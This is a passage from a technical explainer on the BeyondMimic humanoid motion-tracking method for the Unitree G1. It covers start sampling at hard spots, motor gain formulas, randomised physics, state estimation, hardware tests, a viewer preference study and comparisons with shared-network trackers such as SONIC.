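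When Chen trained a policy on this movement alone, it failed all 16 test runs up to iteration 1,000 but none of 128 from iteration 1,250 onwards, so the robot could learn the movement. In the full mix, the ten seconds before the hard spot received between 0.6% and 1.5% of the starts, already five to thirteen times what uniform sampling would have given them. Chen then made 10% of all starts fall within those ten seconds. With this change, the policy failed none of 256 test runs between iterations 1,750 and 3,000. Without it, the same run still failed 19% of the time at iteration 2,500 and 2.3% at iteration 3,000.

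Several other remedies, including repairing the reference motion and giving the training algorithm more data from the points of failure, made no difference. Each figure comes from a single run, and Chen's training method differs from BeyondMimic's. Still, the results suggest that the amount of practice before a hard spot can determine whether a robot learns it.

### When failures are a poor guide

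The scheme starts more attempts where the robot fails more often, but extra practice doesn't help if the movement is impossible. For example, faulty retargeting can leave a foot below the floor, and the robot then fails there every time. As the robot improves elsewhere, it wastes a growing share of its practice on the impossible part. Suppose one second of a recording is impossible and the robot fails 20% of the time in another. The impossible second gets five times as many starts at first, and fifty times as many once the other second's failure rate has fallen to 2%.

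Some later projects that use one-second bins and failure counts have therefore added limits. *OmniTrack* (2026) keeps the probability of each bin within a fixed range. *X-WBC* (2026), which trains a controller for several kinds of humanoid, caps a bin's failure rate at 50 times the average and removes bins that fail 98% of the time. It also draws starts from the four seconds before recent failures and spreads 10% of the starts evenly.

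The opposite problem arises when the robot performs part of the motion badly but never fails. BeyondMimic does not end an attempt because of horizontal errors, so a robot that waves its arms at the right height but half a metre to the wrong side has a failure rate of zero for that part. It then practises that part no more than one it performs perfectly.

*RedirectMimic* (2026) faces a similar problem. Its policy has to replace part of a recorded movement with a different one, but a robot that carries on with the original stays upright and never counts as failing. *RedirectMimic* therefore reserves some of the training starts for the replaced stretches and the moments just before them. It leaves these extra attempts out of the failure statistics, which still measure how hard the motion is to track.

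In *SuperMimic*, Liao, also the first author of BeyondMimic, and a new group of colleagues replaced failure rates altogether. For each one-second bin they keep a running estimate $G_b$ of the reward the robot collects from there on, with later reward counting for less. They then choose starts in three ways:

- 50% evenly over all bins
- 40% with a weight proportional to $\exp(-25\,G_b/G_{\max})$, where $G_{\max}$ is the highest possible value of $G_b$
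- 10% in proportion to how much weight each bin had in the past, so that the robot keeps practising hard parts after it has learned them

In the second group, a bin where the robot earns 80% of the maximum gets about 12 times the weight of a bin where it earns 90%. The robot therefore practises poorly tracked parts more often, even if it never falls in them. The rule needs no separate term for the run-up to a fall, because an approaching fall lowers the estimate for the seconds before it. With the discount used in *SuperMimic*, reward two seconds ahead counts for 37% as much as immediate reward. Half of the starts are uniform, which limits how much practice goes to a stretch the robot cannot track. The new rule looks better suited to finding the hard parts, but *SuperMimic* reports no direct comparison with the old one.

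Chen raises a subtler objection, which applies to any statistics gathered during training. During training, the policy acts with added random noise and under domain randomisation. Some parts of the motion are hard only under those conditions, and they keep getting extra practice that the finished policy doesn't need. Parts that are hard only for the finished policy, for example because its small errors build up over minutes of uninterrupted motion, get no extra practice. When Chen increased the share of starts based on training failures by a factor of 1.7, the late failures remained.

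Chen's solution is to test the policy regularly as it would actually run, without noise or varied physics. Every 125 iterations, 1,489 simulated robots together cover the whole library. Each robot tests a six-second stretch but starts four to nine seconds before it, so that the policy has time to drift. Each failure raises the probability of starting in the one-second bin where it occurred and in the ten bins before it. These probabilities determine 15% of all starts.

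In an earlier version of BlinkMimic, this cut late failures from 55 to 14 over three training runs, out of 7,680 test runs in each case. In the final version, which already had fewer failures, they fell from 18 to 9. The second result is weak evidence because the counts varied so much between training runs: 1, 8 and 0 with the extra tests, and 10, 0 and 8 without them.

A hard stretch of the motion can also get a smaller share of the practice than of the starts. In one run that Chen examined, 15.6% of attempts started in a hard stretch, but it made up only 10.3% of the situations the robots went through, mostly because those attempts continued into easier parts.

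BeyondMimic also counts failures on robots with varied physics and random pushes, so its failure statistics could be misleading in the same way. The risk is probably smaller because each first-stage policy learns only one recording. A hard second in a three-minute dance shares practice time with about 180 others, compared with roughly 8,800 in Chen's library.

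## Motor stiffness, randomised physics and the move to a real robot

At each control step, the policy outputs one number for each joint. This number is not a torque. It determines a target angle for the joint, called the *setpoint*, and a simple rule converts the gap between the setpoint $q_{\mathrm{set}}$ and the actual angle $q$ into a torque $\tau$:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\mathrm{set}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

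The first term works like a spring of stiffness $k_p$ that pulls the joint towards the setpoint. The second works like the damper on a door, resisting movement more strongly the faster the joint turns. Engineers call the two constants *gains*. The motor controllers usually apply the rule more often than the policy updates the setpoint. In *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), another project with a G1, the policy runs 50 times a second and the motor controllers run 500 times a second.

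### Choosing the gains

Liao and colleagues calculate the gains from a formula instead of tuning them joint by joint:

$$k_p = I\,\omega^2, \qquad k_d = 2\,I\,\zeta\,\omega$$

- $I$ is the *reflected inertia*, the motor's resistance to changes in speed as felt at the joint. Gears multiply it: if the motor turns ten times for each turn of the joint, its inertia counts a hundredfold.
- $\omega$ is the natural frequency, at which the joint would swing back and forth on its spring if there were no damper.
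- $\zeta$ is the damping ratio. At 1, the joint settles as fast as it can without overshooting. Below 1 it overshoots, and above 1 it approaches the setpoint more slowly.

In August 2025, the team used a natural frequency of 10 Hz and a damping ratio of 2 for every joint. The formula needs the frequency in radians per second, so *Tutorial 3*, a guide to modelling robot motors, converts 10 Hz to $10 \times 2\pi$, or 62.8.

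Some of the G1's hip joints have a reflected inertia of about 0.01 kg m² and a maximum torque of about 80 N m. A joint with these values has a stiffness of $0.01 \times 62.8^2$, or about 39.5 N m per radian, and a damping of $2 \times 0.01 \times 2 \times 62.8$, or about 2.5 N m per radian per second. If the setpoint is 0.3 radians (17 degrees) ahead of the joint, the stiffness term produces a torque of 11.8 N m. If the joint is already turning towards the setpoint at 2 radians per second, the damping term subtracts 5 N m, leaving 6.8 N m.

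The damping ratio of 2 compensates for a known error in the formula, which underestimates the inertia because it includes the motor but not the attached limb. If the true inertia is four times as high, the actual damping ratio is 1, because the ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of the inertia. If the team had started from a ratio of 1, the same joint would end up at 0.5 and overshoot each new setpoint by about 16%.

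The policy's raw output $a$ also has to become an angle:

$$q_{\mathrm{set}} = \bar q + \alpha\,a, \qquad \alpha = 0.25\,\frac{\tau_{\max}}{k_p}$$

Here $\bar q$ is a fixed angle from the robot's default pose and $\tau_{\max}$ is the joint's maximum torque. For the example joint, $\alpha$ is $0.25 \times 80 / 39.5$, or about 0.51 radians. An output of 1 therefore moves the setpoint 29 degrees from the default angle. If the joint is at the default angle, the spring then produces 20 N m, a quarter of the maximum. Under the same conditions, a weak wrist and a strong knee each produce a quarter of their own maximum, so random outputs early in training affect all joints to a comparable degree. Liao and colleagues call this a heuristic. It assumes that the robot usually touches the ground in roughly its default pose, and that the manufacturer gave stronger motors to the joints that carry more load.

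*General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026), which presents another G1 controller, uses the same scale and describes it as a way to stay within the torque limits. The scale alone doesn't guarantee this, because an output of 5 would call for 100 N m from the example joint, whose motor can produce at most 80 N m.

### Why the joints are soft

Many animation researchers use much stiffer joints. A stiff spring pulls the joint almost exactly to its setpoint, so the policy can control the pose almost directly, at least for limbs that aren't touching anything. This works in simulation because the simulated sensors have no noise and the motors never overheat or break.

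Unitree's default gains for the G1 are also fairly stiff. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* gives their stiffness as 200 for the hips and 300 for the knees. For a knee with a reflected inertia of 0.025 kg m², about right for the G1, BeyondMimic's formula gives a stiffness of 99 and a damping of 6.3. That damping is close to Unitree's 6, so the main difference is BeyondMimic's lower stiffness.

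Liao and colleagues give three reasons why high stiffness causes trouble on hardware:

- It amplifies sensor noise. An error of 0.01 radians in a joint angle changes the torque by 3 N m at a stiffness of 300, but by only 0.4 N m at 39.5.
- It makes impacts harder. If a landing suddenly forces a joint 0.2 radians away from its setpoint, the stiff spring pushes back with 60 N m and the soft one with 8.
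- It hides information about torque. The policy receives its own previous action and the current joint angles, and the gap between setpoint and angle indicates how hard the motor is pushing. A steady load of 20 N m opens a gap of 29 degrees in the soft joint but less than 4 degrees in the stiff one, where noise can easily mask changes in it.

With soft joints, the setpoint can be far from the angle the joint should reach. Suppose the robot stands on a bent leg, with the knee 0.3 radians short of its mechanical stop, and needs 40 N m at the knee to keep the leg from buckling. With a stiffness of 39.5, the setpoint has to be about 1 radian ahead of the knee, or 0.7 radians beyond the stop. If the software limited the setpoint to the stop, the joint could supply only 12 N m and the leg would give way. BeyondMimic therefore allows setpoints outside the joint limits. The joint itself must still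 stay within those limits, and the reward includes a penalty for getting too close to them.

A robot with soft joints can still move precisely. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) trained a policy with soft gains to hold a pose while random forces pushed the robot. The policy learned to push back, so the robot behaved stiffly. They also trained policies for several robots, including a simulated G1 that had to walk at a set speed, and found working policies with both soft and stiff gains, as long as they adjusted other training settings to match.

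The gains mattered more when the policies moved to a real robot. Bronars and colleagues trained a robot arm to reach for targets, after calibrating the simulator separately for each combination of gains. Stiff gains with strong damping gave by far the best match between simulator and reality in the calibration tests, yet policies trained with those gains transferred worst and made the arm shake at high frequency. The arm didn't shake when it followed smooth commands, so the problem came from the loop between policy and motor. A small error in the model changes the policy's input, and the policy reacts. A stiff joint turns this reaction into a large torque, which moves the arm further from the situations in the training data. Varying the physical parameters by 10% during training did not stop the shaking. Running the policy at 10 steps per second instead of 100 reduced the share of test runs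 that shook from 21.8% to 5.0%.

Soft joints with strong damping, the combination BeyondMimic aims for, transferred much better. This supports the team's choice, but the findings come from an arm bolted to a table, which cannot fall over and doesn't have to absorb its own weight on landing. Bronars and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to whole-body control.

### Three properties and some pushes

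BeyondMimic randomises only three physical properties during training. The August preprint doesn't give their ranges, but three later projects with the G1 give an idea of their size. These are *PHUMA*, *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *HuMBLE* (2026). *PHUMA* describes its ranges as BeyondMimic's.

- **Friction between the robot and the ground.** *PHUMA* and Wang and colleagues vary the static coefficient from 0.3 to 1.6, and *HuMBLE* from 0.6 to 1.3.
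- **The zero point of each joint.** BeyondMimic shifts the measured angles and the setpoints together, as a badly calibrated joint would. *PHUMA* uses up to 0.025 radians (1.4 degrees) in either direction, enough to move the foot of a 60-centimetre leg by 1.5 centimetres. Wang and colleagues use 0.01 radians.
- **The torso's centre of mass.** All three projects move it by up to 2.5 centimetres forwards or backwards. Wang and colleagues and *HuMBLE* also move it by up to 5 centimetres sideways and vertically.

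*PHUMA* also varies the gains by 10%, which Liao and colleagues don't mention. *HuMBLE* also varies the mass of each body and the friction inside some joints.

The BeyondMimic team also disturbs the robot during training but doesn't specify how. A common method is to change the robot's speed suddenly, as if someone had shoved it. Wang and colleagues do this every one to three seconds, with up to 0.5 metres per second forwards or sideways and some added spin. A robot that has practised only perfect attempts stays close to the reference motion and never learns to recover. The shoves let it practise recovering in situations where it has to take an extra step.

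### Is less randomisation better?

Liao and colleagues object to heavy randomisation because each additional property that varies can force the policy to compromise. For example, one of the motions they ran on the real G1 was a sprint out and back. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the robot can decelerate at no more than about 3 metres per second squared before its feet slide, while a coefficient of 0.6 lets it brake twice as hard. The policy has no measurement of friction and, because its input is a single snapshot, no record of how the last few steps went. To stay upright on every floor in the training range, it has to start braking early on all of them.

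The team instead models the robot accurately and randomises only what remains uncertain. For example, if the simulated motor is close to the real one, training does not need to cover a wide range of motor behaviour. If *PHUMA*'s ranges match BeyondMimic's, the randomisation is light mainly in that it varies few properties, because a friction range of 0.3 to 1.6 is wide.

BeyondMimic says its results are probably due to this modelling, the choice of inputs and outputs, and fast software that keeps the delay between sensing and acting short. In August, the researchers did not train policies with more randomisation or stiffer joints for comparison, so how much each factor contributed is unknown.

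*OmniXtreme* provides some evidence on the other side. Wang and colleagues trained a single policy for many extreme motions with moderate randomisation, because they too had found that too much randomness ruins performance. They then froze it and trained a second, small network to add corrections to its actions under harsher conditions. On a real G1, they tested what happened as they added three measures one after another:

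| Skill | First policy alone | With motor limits | With harsher randomisation too | With a penalty on hard braking too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | inconsistent | stable | stable | stable |
| Breakdancing | inconsistent | inconsistent | stable | stable |
| Acrobatics | failed | inconsistent | failed, mostly when power protection cut in | stable |

A real motor produces less torque the faster it spins, and the motor limits account for this. Many simulations mostly use a simple torque cap instead, including BeyondMimic's, according to Wang and colleagues. The braking penalty applies mainly to the knees, whose motors absorb energy and act as generators when the robot lands. The resulting surge can trigger the robot's electrical protection.

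The breakdancing result contradicts Liao and colleagues less than it first appears to, because the harsher randomisation left the ranges for friction, joint zero points and centre of mass unchanged. It mostly added larger errors in the starting pose and speed, steps of up to a centimetre in the floor, and contacts that bounce. Wang and colleagues also let attempts continue when the robot strayed further from the reference motion, which gave it more chance to practise recovering. So the result is better evidence for training with worse disturbances than for randomising the robot's own body more widely. The order of the tests also makes it unclear whether the randomisation would have worked without the motor limits.

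### Learning the errors from the real robot

The main alternative is a learned correction, as in ASAP. In CMU Robotics Institute's *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility*, ASAP's developers report large reductions in tracking error. A learned correction is attractive mainly because it can include effects that no one thought to model, such as flexing parts or play in the gears, and because the policy doesn't have to be cautious enough to work on a whole range of possible robots.

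The drawback is that recording how a real cartwheel differs from a simulated one requires the robot to attempt real cartwheels with a policy that doesn't yet transfer well. If each motion needs its own correction, as Liao and colleagues believe, collecting this data would be a serious obstacle for a method that is supposed to learn a new skill from only a new recording. BeyondMimic avoids this by using no hardware data in training.

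### Running on the robot

The tracking policies run on the G1's own processor and need no graphics processor. The network is small enough that one calculation takes less than a millisecond, while a control step lasts 20 milliseconds (50 steps per second). Wang and colleagues' larger model takes about 10 milliseconds on the G1's onboard graphics hardware. Speed matters because the robot keeps moving during the calculation. A leg swinging at 10 radians per second turns about 11 degrees in 20 milliseconds.

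A separate program estimates the robot's position, speed and orientation 500 times a second from onboard sensors, including the joint encoders and an inertial unit. The inertial unit provides forward and sideways tilt, as *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes. No external cameras tracked the robot in these experiments, though the team did use motion capture in the later demonstrations with the diffusion model, according to the BeyondMimic project page.

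The inertial unit also measures acceleration. In principle, adding up acceleration over time gives speed, and adding up speed gives position, but the errors add up too. If the sensor is off by a constant 0.05 metres per second squared, after ten seconds the estimated speed is wrong by 0.5 metres per second and the position by 2.5 metres.

The legs provide a correction, because if a foot is flat on the ground and not sliding, any movement of the leg's joints must move the pelvis. For example, if a straight 60-centimetre leg rotates about a fixed ankle at 1 radian per second, the hip moves at 0.6 metres per second. *State Estimation for a Humanoid Robot* (Rotella, Bloesch and colleagues, 2014) combines the two sources in a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that weights each measurement by how reliable it is. The filter handles feet that touch down and lift off at any time, and needs no assumptions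 about the gait or terrain.

BeyondMimic also uses a Kalman filter and a *momentum observer*. The observer calculates how the robot should move given its motor torques and gravity, then uses any difference from the measured motion to estimate outside forces, such as the ground pushing on a foot. This indicates which foot is bearing weight, so the soles don't need pressure sensors.

### When the wrong part touches the ground

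The correction depends on knowing which part of the robot is stationary. In walking and most dancing, that part is a foot. When the robot gets up from the floor, it may be resting on a knee, a forearm or its back while its feet slide or swing freely.

Suppose the robot sits on the floor and pulls its right foot towards itself at 0.5 metres per second. If the estimator treats that foot as fixed, it calculates that the pelvis is moving towards the foot at the same speed. After one second the estimated position is half a metre off, although the pelvis hasn't moved. The policy then acts to correct this false position error during a movement in which balancing is already difficult. Liao and colleagues report occasional failures of this kind, particularly when the robot is getting up.

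They used two workarounds for motions with a lot of unusual contact. The first was lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances to the surroundings. By matching each scan with earlier ones and combining the result with the inertial measurements, the robot can determine its position no matter which part of it touches the floor. The second was the reduced set of inputs, which leaves out position and linear speed so that a bad estimate of either can't affect the policy. Wang and colleagues' policy uses neither quantity for any of its motions, including breakdancing, so neither is essential for agility.

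Liao and colleagues left a better estimator to future work. Baumgartner, Müller and colleagues address part of the problem in *CoCo-InEKF* (2026). They argue that a yes-or-no decision about contact is too crude, since a foot may touch with only its edge or slide in one direction while holding in another. Their estimator uses a learned, continuous measure of how much each contact may be moving and in which directions, so a foot that is slipping forwards can still provide information about sideways motion.

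### The published code

The team published its tracking software in two parts. One part, HybridRobotics' training code, converts reference motions, trains the policies and evaluates them. It also calculates stiffness, damping and action scale for each robot, so someone with a different humanoid can start from that robot's motor data instead of tuning the gains by hand.

HybridRobotics' *BeyondMimic Motion Tracking Inference* software runs a policy on the robot. It reads the network, the reference motion, the joint order and the gains from a single file. Keeping the gains with the network prevents the dangerous mistake of running a policy with different gains from those used in training. For example, if a policy trained with a joint stiffness of 40 N m/rad ran at 200, a setpoint half a radian away would produce 100 N m of torque instead of 20.

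The same software can first run the policy in the MuJoCo simulator. According to the instructions, the user connects a computer to the real robot with an Ethernet cable, although Liao and colleagues ran their policies on board. The operator starts in a standby mode that holds the joints in position, then switches to the policy with the remote control. Another button triggers an emergency stop, which leaves only damping on, so the joints resist movement but no longer hold a pose. A disclaimer warns that running the models on real robots is dangerous and at the user's own risk.

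Liao and colleagues said in August that others could use the code to reproduce their tracking results on robots of the same type. Other systems have also built on it. NVIDIA, for example, lists it as one of the sources for parts of its whole-body control software.

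## How well the Unitree G1 copied human motions

The team tested its tracking policies in simulation and then on the physical G1. In August 2025, the simulated test covered whole recordings, while the robot performed mostly shorter clips that the team chose.

### Whole recordings in a second simulator

Liao and colleagues ran the policies for their random 25 of the 40 LAFAN1 recordings in the second simulator, MuJoCo, and every policy got through its recording from beginning to end. (Their list of test runs actually contains 28 different recordings, all with the same result.)

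Because the choice was random, the result says something about the other recordings too. Suppose three of the 40 had been too hard for the method. The chance that a random 25 would miss all three is

$$\frac{15}{40}\times\frac{14}{39}\times\frac{13}{38} \approx 0.046$$

or less than 5%. A single impossible recording could have escaped more easily, with a chance of 37.5%. The method therefore probably works in simulation for at least 38 of the 40. (The requirement of at least one recording per category changes these figures slightly.)

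Nobody had checked that a robot could perform the recordings, which makes this result better than it may sound. According to Robotics 24/7, Unitree's retargeting kept the joints within their limits but ignored the robot's dynamics and the strength of its motors. Each policy had to work around any passage that was physically impossible for the robot, and none of these passages made it fall.

Completing a recording is a weak test of quality. Liao and colleagues didn't say how many times they ran each policy, or whether they pushed the robot during these tests. A robot whose policy succeeds once in an undisturbed simulation could still fall in one run out of ten on a real floor.

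### Choosing clips for the robot

The team's test field was too small for many of the full recordings, in which people walk, run and jump around a studio. Liao and colleagues therefore selected 29 clips for the robot, and deliberately chose difficult ones with fast movement or a lot of contact with the ground. Four were the short motions from earlier robot projects. The other 25 came from LAFAN1:

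| Type of recording | Recordings completed in simulation | Clips run on the robot | Combined length of the clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 6 | 8 | 3 min 4 s |
| Dancing | 7 | 5 | 4 min 18 s, plus one whole dance and the end of another |
| Falling and getting up | 3 | 4 | 1 min 13 s |
| Running | 4 | 3 | 1 min 38 s |
| Jumping | 3 | 3 | 49 s |
| Fighting and sports | 5 | 2 | 9 s, plus the end of one recording |

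If the whole dance lasts about three minutes, the robot performed at least 14 minutes of LAFAN1 motion, roughly a sixth of what the policies completed in simulation. About half of that time was dancing. More than half of the clips with a stated start and end last 20 seconds or less, but two dance clips last about two minutes each. The long clips are valuable because they test how the robot performs as its position estimate drifts and its motors heat up, and a ten-second stunt is too short to test this well.

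The BeyondMimic project page shows 24 clips, which come from only 14 recordings, about half of the recordings. In August, the robot did not perform motions from any of the three recordings devoted purely to fighting.

Choosing hard clips made the test tougher than a random sample, which would have contained a lot of ordinary walking. However, the people who built the system chose the clips, and they didn't say whether they did so before or after trying motions on the robot, so they could have left out any that it failed at. The results are good evidence of what the robot can do, but not of how often it would succeed with a recording that someone else picked.

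Estimating a failure rate takes a much larger set of motions, with none left out. SuperMimic's *Compute is no longer the bottleneck* compares two later trackers in simulation on the same 129,514 motions. SONIC failed 179 of them and SuperMimic failed none. At SONIC's rate of about one failure in 720 motions, a random set of 29 would include a failure about 4% of the time. Nobody could run that many motions on a physical robot, though, and simulated failure counts give little information about slipping feet or drifting position estimates.

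According to Frontier's summary, Liao and colleagues used the manufacturer's figures for the robot's physical properties and did no *system identification* for the 30 clips in the November 2025 preprint. System identification means measuring how a robot responds and adjusting the simulator to match. Skipping it makes the transfer more impressive, because the policies had to work despite any unmeasured differences between this robot and those figures.

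By NetEase's figures, the journal article's 21 clips average about 43 seconds and total about 15 minutes. The amount of motion shown on hardware seems to have changed little since August, while the training material grew from about 1.5 hours to 2.5 hours.

### Four kinds of motion

Liao and colleagues sorted the August clips into four groups, which test different abilities.

The robot performed two short stunts from earlier projects, Ronaldo's goal celebration and the side kick from KungfuBot. According to Liao and colleagues, those projects had shown each motion only once. Their robot did each one five times in a row, with an operator restarting it by hand each time, and the team saw no loss of stability or quality.

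Five successes in a row are strong evidence that a policy doesn't usually fail, but they don't prove that it is very reliable. If $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of five successes is $p^5$. For a policy that falls once in five attempts on average, this is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. For a policy that succeeds 55% of the time, it is about 5%.

The robot balanced on one leg and held the swallow pose, in which it leans forward on one leg with the other stretched out behind. Both motions come from HuB. The robot completed the poses but sometimes had to catch its balance.

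Balancing on one leg can be hard for a robot because a badly calibrated joint or a slightly wrong centre of mass pushes it in the same direction for several seconds, and it can't put the other foot down without spoiling the pose. In a dance, the same error has little time to unbalance the robot before the next step. HuB's policies, each tuned for a single motion, may well be steadier in one-legged poses, but Liao and colleagues published no side-by-side test in August.

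**Highly dynamic motions.** The robot hopped on one leg and on both, did two cartwheels in a row, sprinted out and back, and jumped forwards with half and full turns. Liao and colleagues knew of no other humanoid, except perhaps Atlas, that had done these things before. The movements were parts of recordings about three minutes long, so the policy for a spinning jump had also learned the rest of its recording.

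The robot can correct little during a jump. If its centre of mass rises by 20 centimetres, it is in the air for about 0.4 seconds, or 20 control steps, with nothing to push against. It can turn faster by pulling in its arms or slower by spreading them, but otherwise its rotation depends on the spin it had at take-off. If it attempts a full 360-degree turn in the air and takes off with 5% too little spin, it lands 18 degrees short, and its feet meet the floor at the wrong angle.

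In November, Liao and colleagues added aerial cartwheels, spin-kicks and flip-kicks, which are strong evidence of the robot's agility. An aerial cartwheel is harder than an ordinary one because the robot can't use its hands to support its weight or correct its rotation halfway through. Frontier's summary gives no success rate for these moves on the physical robot.

**Stylised motions.** The robot danced the Charleston and the Moonwalk, walked like an elderly person, played badminton and tennis strokes, and went from walking to crawling. It had to reproduce the style of these motions as well as stay upright. For example, a robot could cross the room without falling but lose the step timing and back posture that made the walk look old.

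In August, Liao and colleagues described these motions as instantly recognisable to casual observers, but they reported no test of this. Videos can offer some support, since anyone can watch the robot and judge. They are less useful for comparing BeyondMimic with other systems, because each team publishes different motions and selects its own footage.

### What a tracking error would show

The August preprint doesn't report tracking errors, such as the average distance between the robot's hands and their targets. It also doesn't give the number of attempts or falls on the physical robot, even for the failures caused by drifting position estimates. The only tracking errors in Frontier's summary of the November preprint are 12.14% for walking and 13.65% for running. These measure how closely the merged model follows speed commands in simulation, which is a different task from copying a recording.

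Without such numbers, the claim of state-of-the-art motion quality is supported mainly by video. The team could easily have measured errors in simulation. On hardware, posture is also fairly easy to check because joint encoders record the actual angles. The robot's position in the room is harder to check because its own estimate drifts and the team had no external cameras to compare it against.

Tracking errors would not settle how human the motion looks, however. Suppose the robot's hand shakes by 1 centimetre to either side, ten times a second. The hand is never more than 1 centimetre from its target, a tiny position error, but its acceleration peaks at

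$$(2\pi \times 10)^2 \times 0.01 \approx 39 \text{ m/s}^2$$

which is four times the acceleration of gravity. Anyone would notice the shaking. A robot that performs the whole dance smoothly but a tenth of a second late has the opposite problem. While its hand moves at 2 metres per second, the error is 20 centimetres, yet a viewer without the original recording would probably see nothing wrong.

Even a perfect copy of an adult's motion might look a little slow on a smaller robot, because shorter legs naturally swing faster, as shorter pendulums do. If the robot's legs are two thirds as long as the performer's, their natural swing takes about 82% as long. Testing whether the robot looks slow would require asking viewers.

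### What 77 viewers preferred

The later preprint includes a study in which 77 people compared BeyondMimic's walking and running with those of the controller built into Unitree's robot. According to Frontier, Liao and colleagues report that participants judged BeyondMimic's motion more human-like and natural in 70.8% of the comparisons. 商傳媒 also reports both figures.

Neither account gives the wording of the questions, the number of clips or separate results for walking and running. "Human-like" and "natural" could have been one question or two. The two terms can get different answers, since a smooth, efficient walk might look natural for a robot without looking human.

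Unless some people skipped questions, each of the 77 participants must have made more than one judgment, because 77 answers can't produce 70.8%. For BeyondMimic, 54 answers would be 70.1% and 55 would be 71.4%. Two judgments per person would fit, with 109 of 154 answers in BeyondMimic's favour.

The preference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, so a cautious calculation treats each person as a single answer. The standard error is then

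$$\sqrt{\frac{0.708 \times 0.292}{77}} \approx 0.052$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 81%, well above the 50% expected if viewers had no preference. This only accounts for the choice of viewers. If they all saw the same one or two pairs of clips, a different walk or a different camera angle could have changed the result.

Reports also differ in how they describe the motions that viewers watched. The clips probably came from the tracking policies, because Frontier refers to BeyondMimic's "tracked" walking and running. That wording isn't conclusive, since the same summary also uses "tracking" for following speed commands. 商傳媒 attributes the motions only to BeyondMimic, shortly after describing the diffusion model, so its readers could easily take the study as a test of that model.

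If viewers were comparing BeyondMimic's walk with that of Unitree's own controller, the comparison favoured BeyondMimic. A tracking policy replays one person's recorded walk, including the arm swing and slight irregularities. It doesn't have to respond to a joystick, whereas Unitree's controller has to start, stop and turn on command. Unitree's designers probably also cared more about keeping customers' robots upright than about making them look human. Viewers were therefore likely to find the copied walk more human.

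The result still has some value, because tracking policies on real robots often shake or move too cautiously, which could have led viewers to prefer the factory controller. They preferred it in up to 29% of the comparisons, depending on whether the study allowed ties.

A comparison with another motion tracker, such as GMT or TWIST, would have been more informative. Viewers could have watched both systems copy the same recording on the same robot and judged which one lost less of the performer's style, which would have directly tested the team's criticism of earlier trackers. Walking and running are also among the easier motions to copy, so the study offers little evidence about the dances, where style matters most.

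### Comparing robots with people

Viewers may prefer one robot controller to another even if both look stiff, so their preference doesn't show how close either comes to moving like a person. Measuring that requires viewers to rate human movement too, but the robot's appearance then interferes with the comparison, since anyone can tell a G1 from a person in a video.

Researchers can remove differences in appearance by estimating the movement in each video and transferring it to the same plain, computer-generated body. Viewers then rate how human each figure's movement looks. People deliberately imitating robots are also useful test cases, because they move stiffly despite having human bodies. BeyondMimic's study avoids differences in appearance more simply if both clips showed the same G1, but it has no human walk as a benchmark.

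The plain body also has disadvantages. Software that estimates poses from video can make mistakes, such as smoothing out the slight shaking that would reveal a robot or adding shaking to a person's movement. Transferring the motion to a body of human proportions can also hide anything that looks odd about an adult's walk on a robot 1.3 metres tall.

Asking people to judge motions is slow, so developers would like to use a formula instead. A check for sliding feet is easy to program, but it would miss an arm twisted in a way no human arm could manage. Another approach compares the statistics of many robot motions with those of many human motions, but the robot motions can score well overall even if they include a few clips that any viewer would immediately reject.

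## One recipe or one network for every motion

"One set-up for every motion" can mean shared training settings or a single network that performs every motion. BeyondMimic's tracking stage has only the shared settings. In August 2025, Liao and colleagues advertised "a single set of hyperparameters" (training settings such as the learning rate), which they used to train a separate network for each recording.

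The distinction between one recipe and one network is easy to miss because BeyondMimic also presents its method as progress in tracking many motions. One BeyondMimic network can learn many movements if they occur in the same recording, such as the steps, spins and cartwheels of a three-minute dance. But the dance network can't perform a sprint from another recording, so the operator has to load a different network. Only the second stage produces a single network for several recordings, by distilling finished policies into one.

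The 2026 journal article seems to have kept this arrangement. *SuperMimic*, by Liao and a new group of colleagues, cites the article as an example of merging many experts, each trained on one clip.

With separate networks, a new recording can't spoil a skill the robot already has, and each network can be small. The experts that Wang and colleagues trained with BeyondMimic's method each have 160 inputs, three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and 29 outputs, which makes about 250,000 adjustable weights. But the number of training runs grows with the number of recordings, and none of the networks can blend one recording into another.

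### Why motions compete

A shared network has one set of weights for all motions, and the training algorithm adjusts them to raise the average reward. Suppose the network is learning nine walks and a cartwheel. A small change to one weight raises the reward for each walk by 1 and lowers the reward for the cartwheel by 5. The average still rises by 0.4, so the algorithm makes the change and the cartwheel gets worse. Researchers call this *gradient interference*. It helps explain why earlier trackers trained on many motions moved so cautiously, and it can make a shared network fail at the hardest motions.

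Wang and colleagues measured the effect by using BeyondMimic-style reinforcement learning to train shared networks on growing sets of extreme motions, then testing each network on the same ten motions. As the training set grew, the robot followed the ten motions less precisely, and beyond a certain number of training motions its success rate dropped sharply. Part of the decline may reflect less practice per motion, if the total amount of training stayed the same.

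In a similar test, *SuperMimic* trained one network on all 40 LAFAN1 recordings, using BeyondMimic's settings for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The network's score was its *normalised return*, the reward it collected as a share of the maximum possible. After 18 hours, it reached 0.60 on one graphics processor (GPU), 0.70 on four and 0.72 on eight. The network was much larger than BeyondMimic's, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the low scores.

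### SONIC: more data and more computing

NVIDIA's SONIC also uses PPO, but on a far larger scale. Its developers trained one network on 317,189 clips totaling 611 hours, using 128 GPUs for seven days. The largest version has 42 million weights, about 170 times as many as one of the BeyondMimic-style experts.

Increasing the size of the network, the amount of data or the number of GPUs on its own improved the results. On 7,016 clips of types of movement absent from the training data, the smallest network (1.2 million weights) succeeded 98.0% of the time, with an average position error of 27.7 millimetres. The largest succeeded 99.6% of the time, with an error of 23.8 millimetres. Using more GPUs improved the results even after the same number of updates, because each update could draw on more attempts. This probably matters most for rare motions, which may hardly appear in a small batch.

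SONIC completed 123 of 124 motions on a real G1, with one attempt at each. The average position error was 25.7 millimetres, compared with 22.3 in simulation, but the error at the feet almost doubled, from 29.0 millimetres in simulation to 53.7 on the robot.

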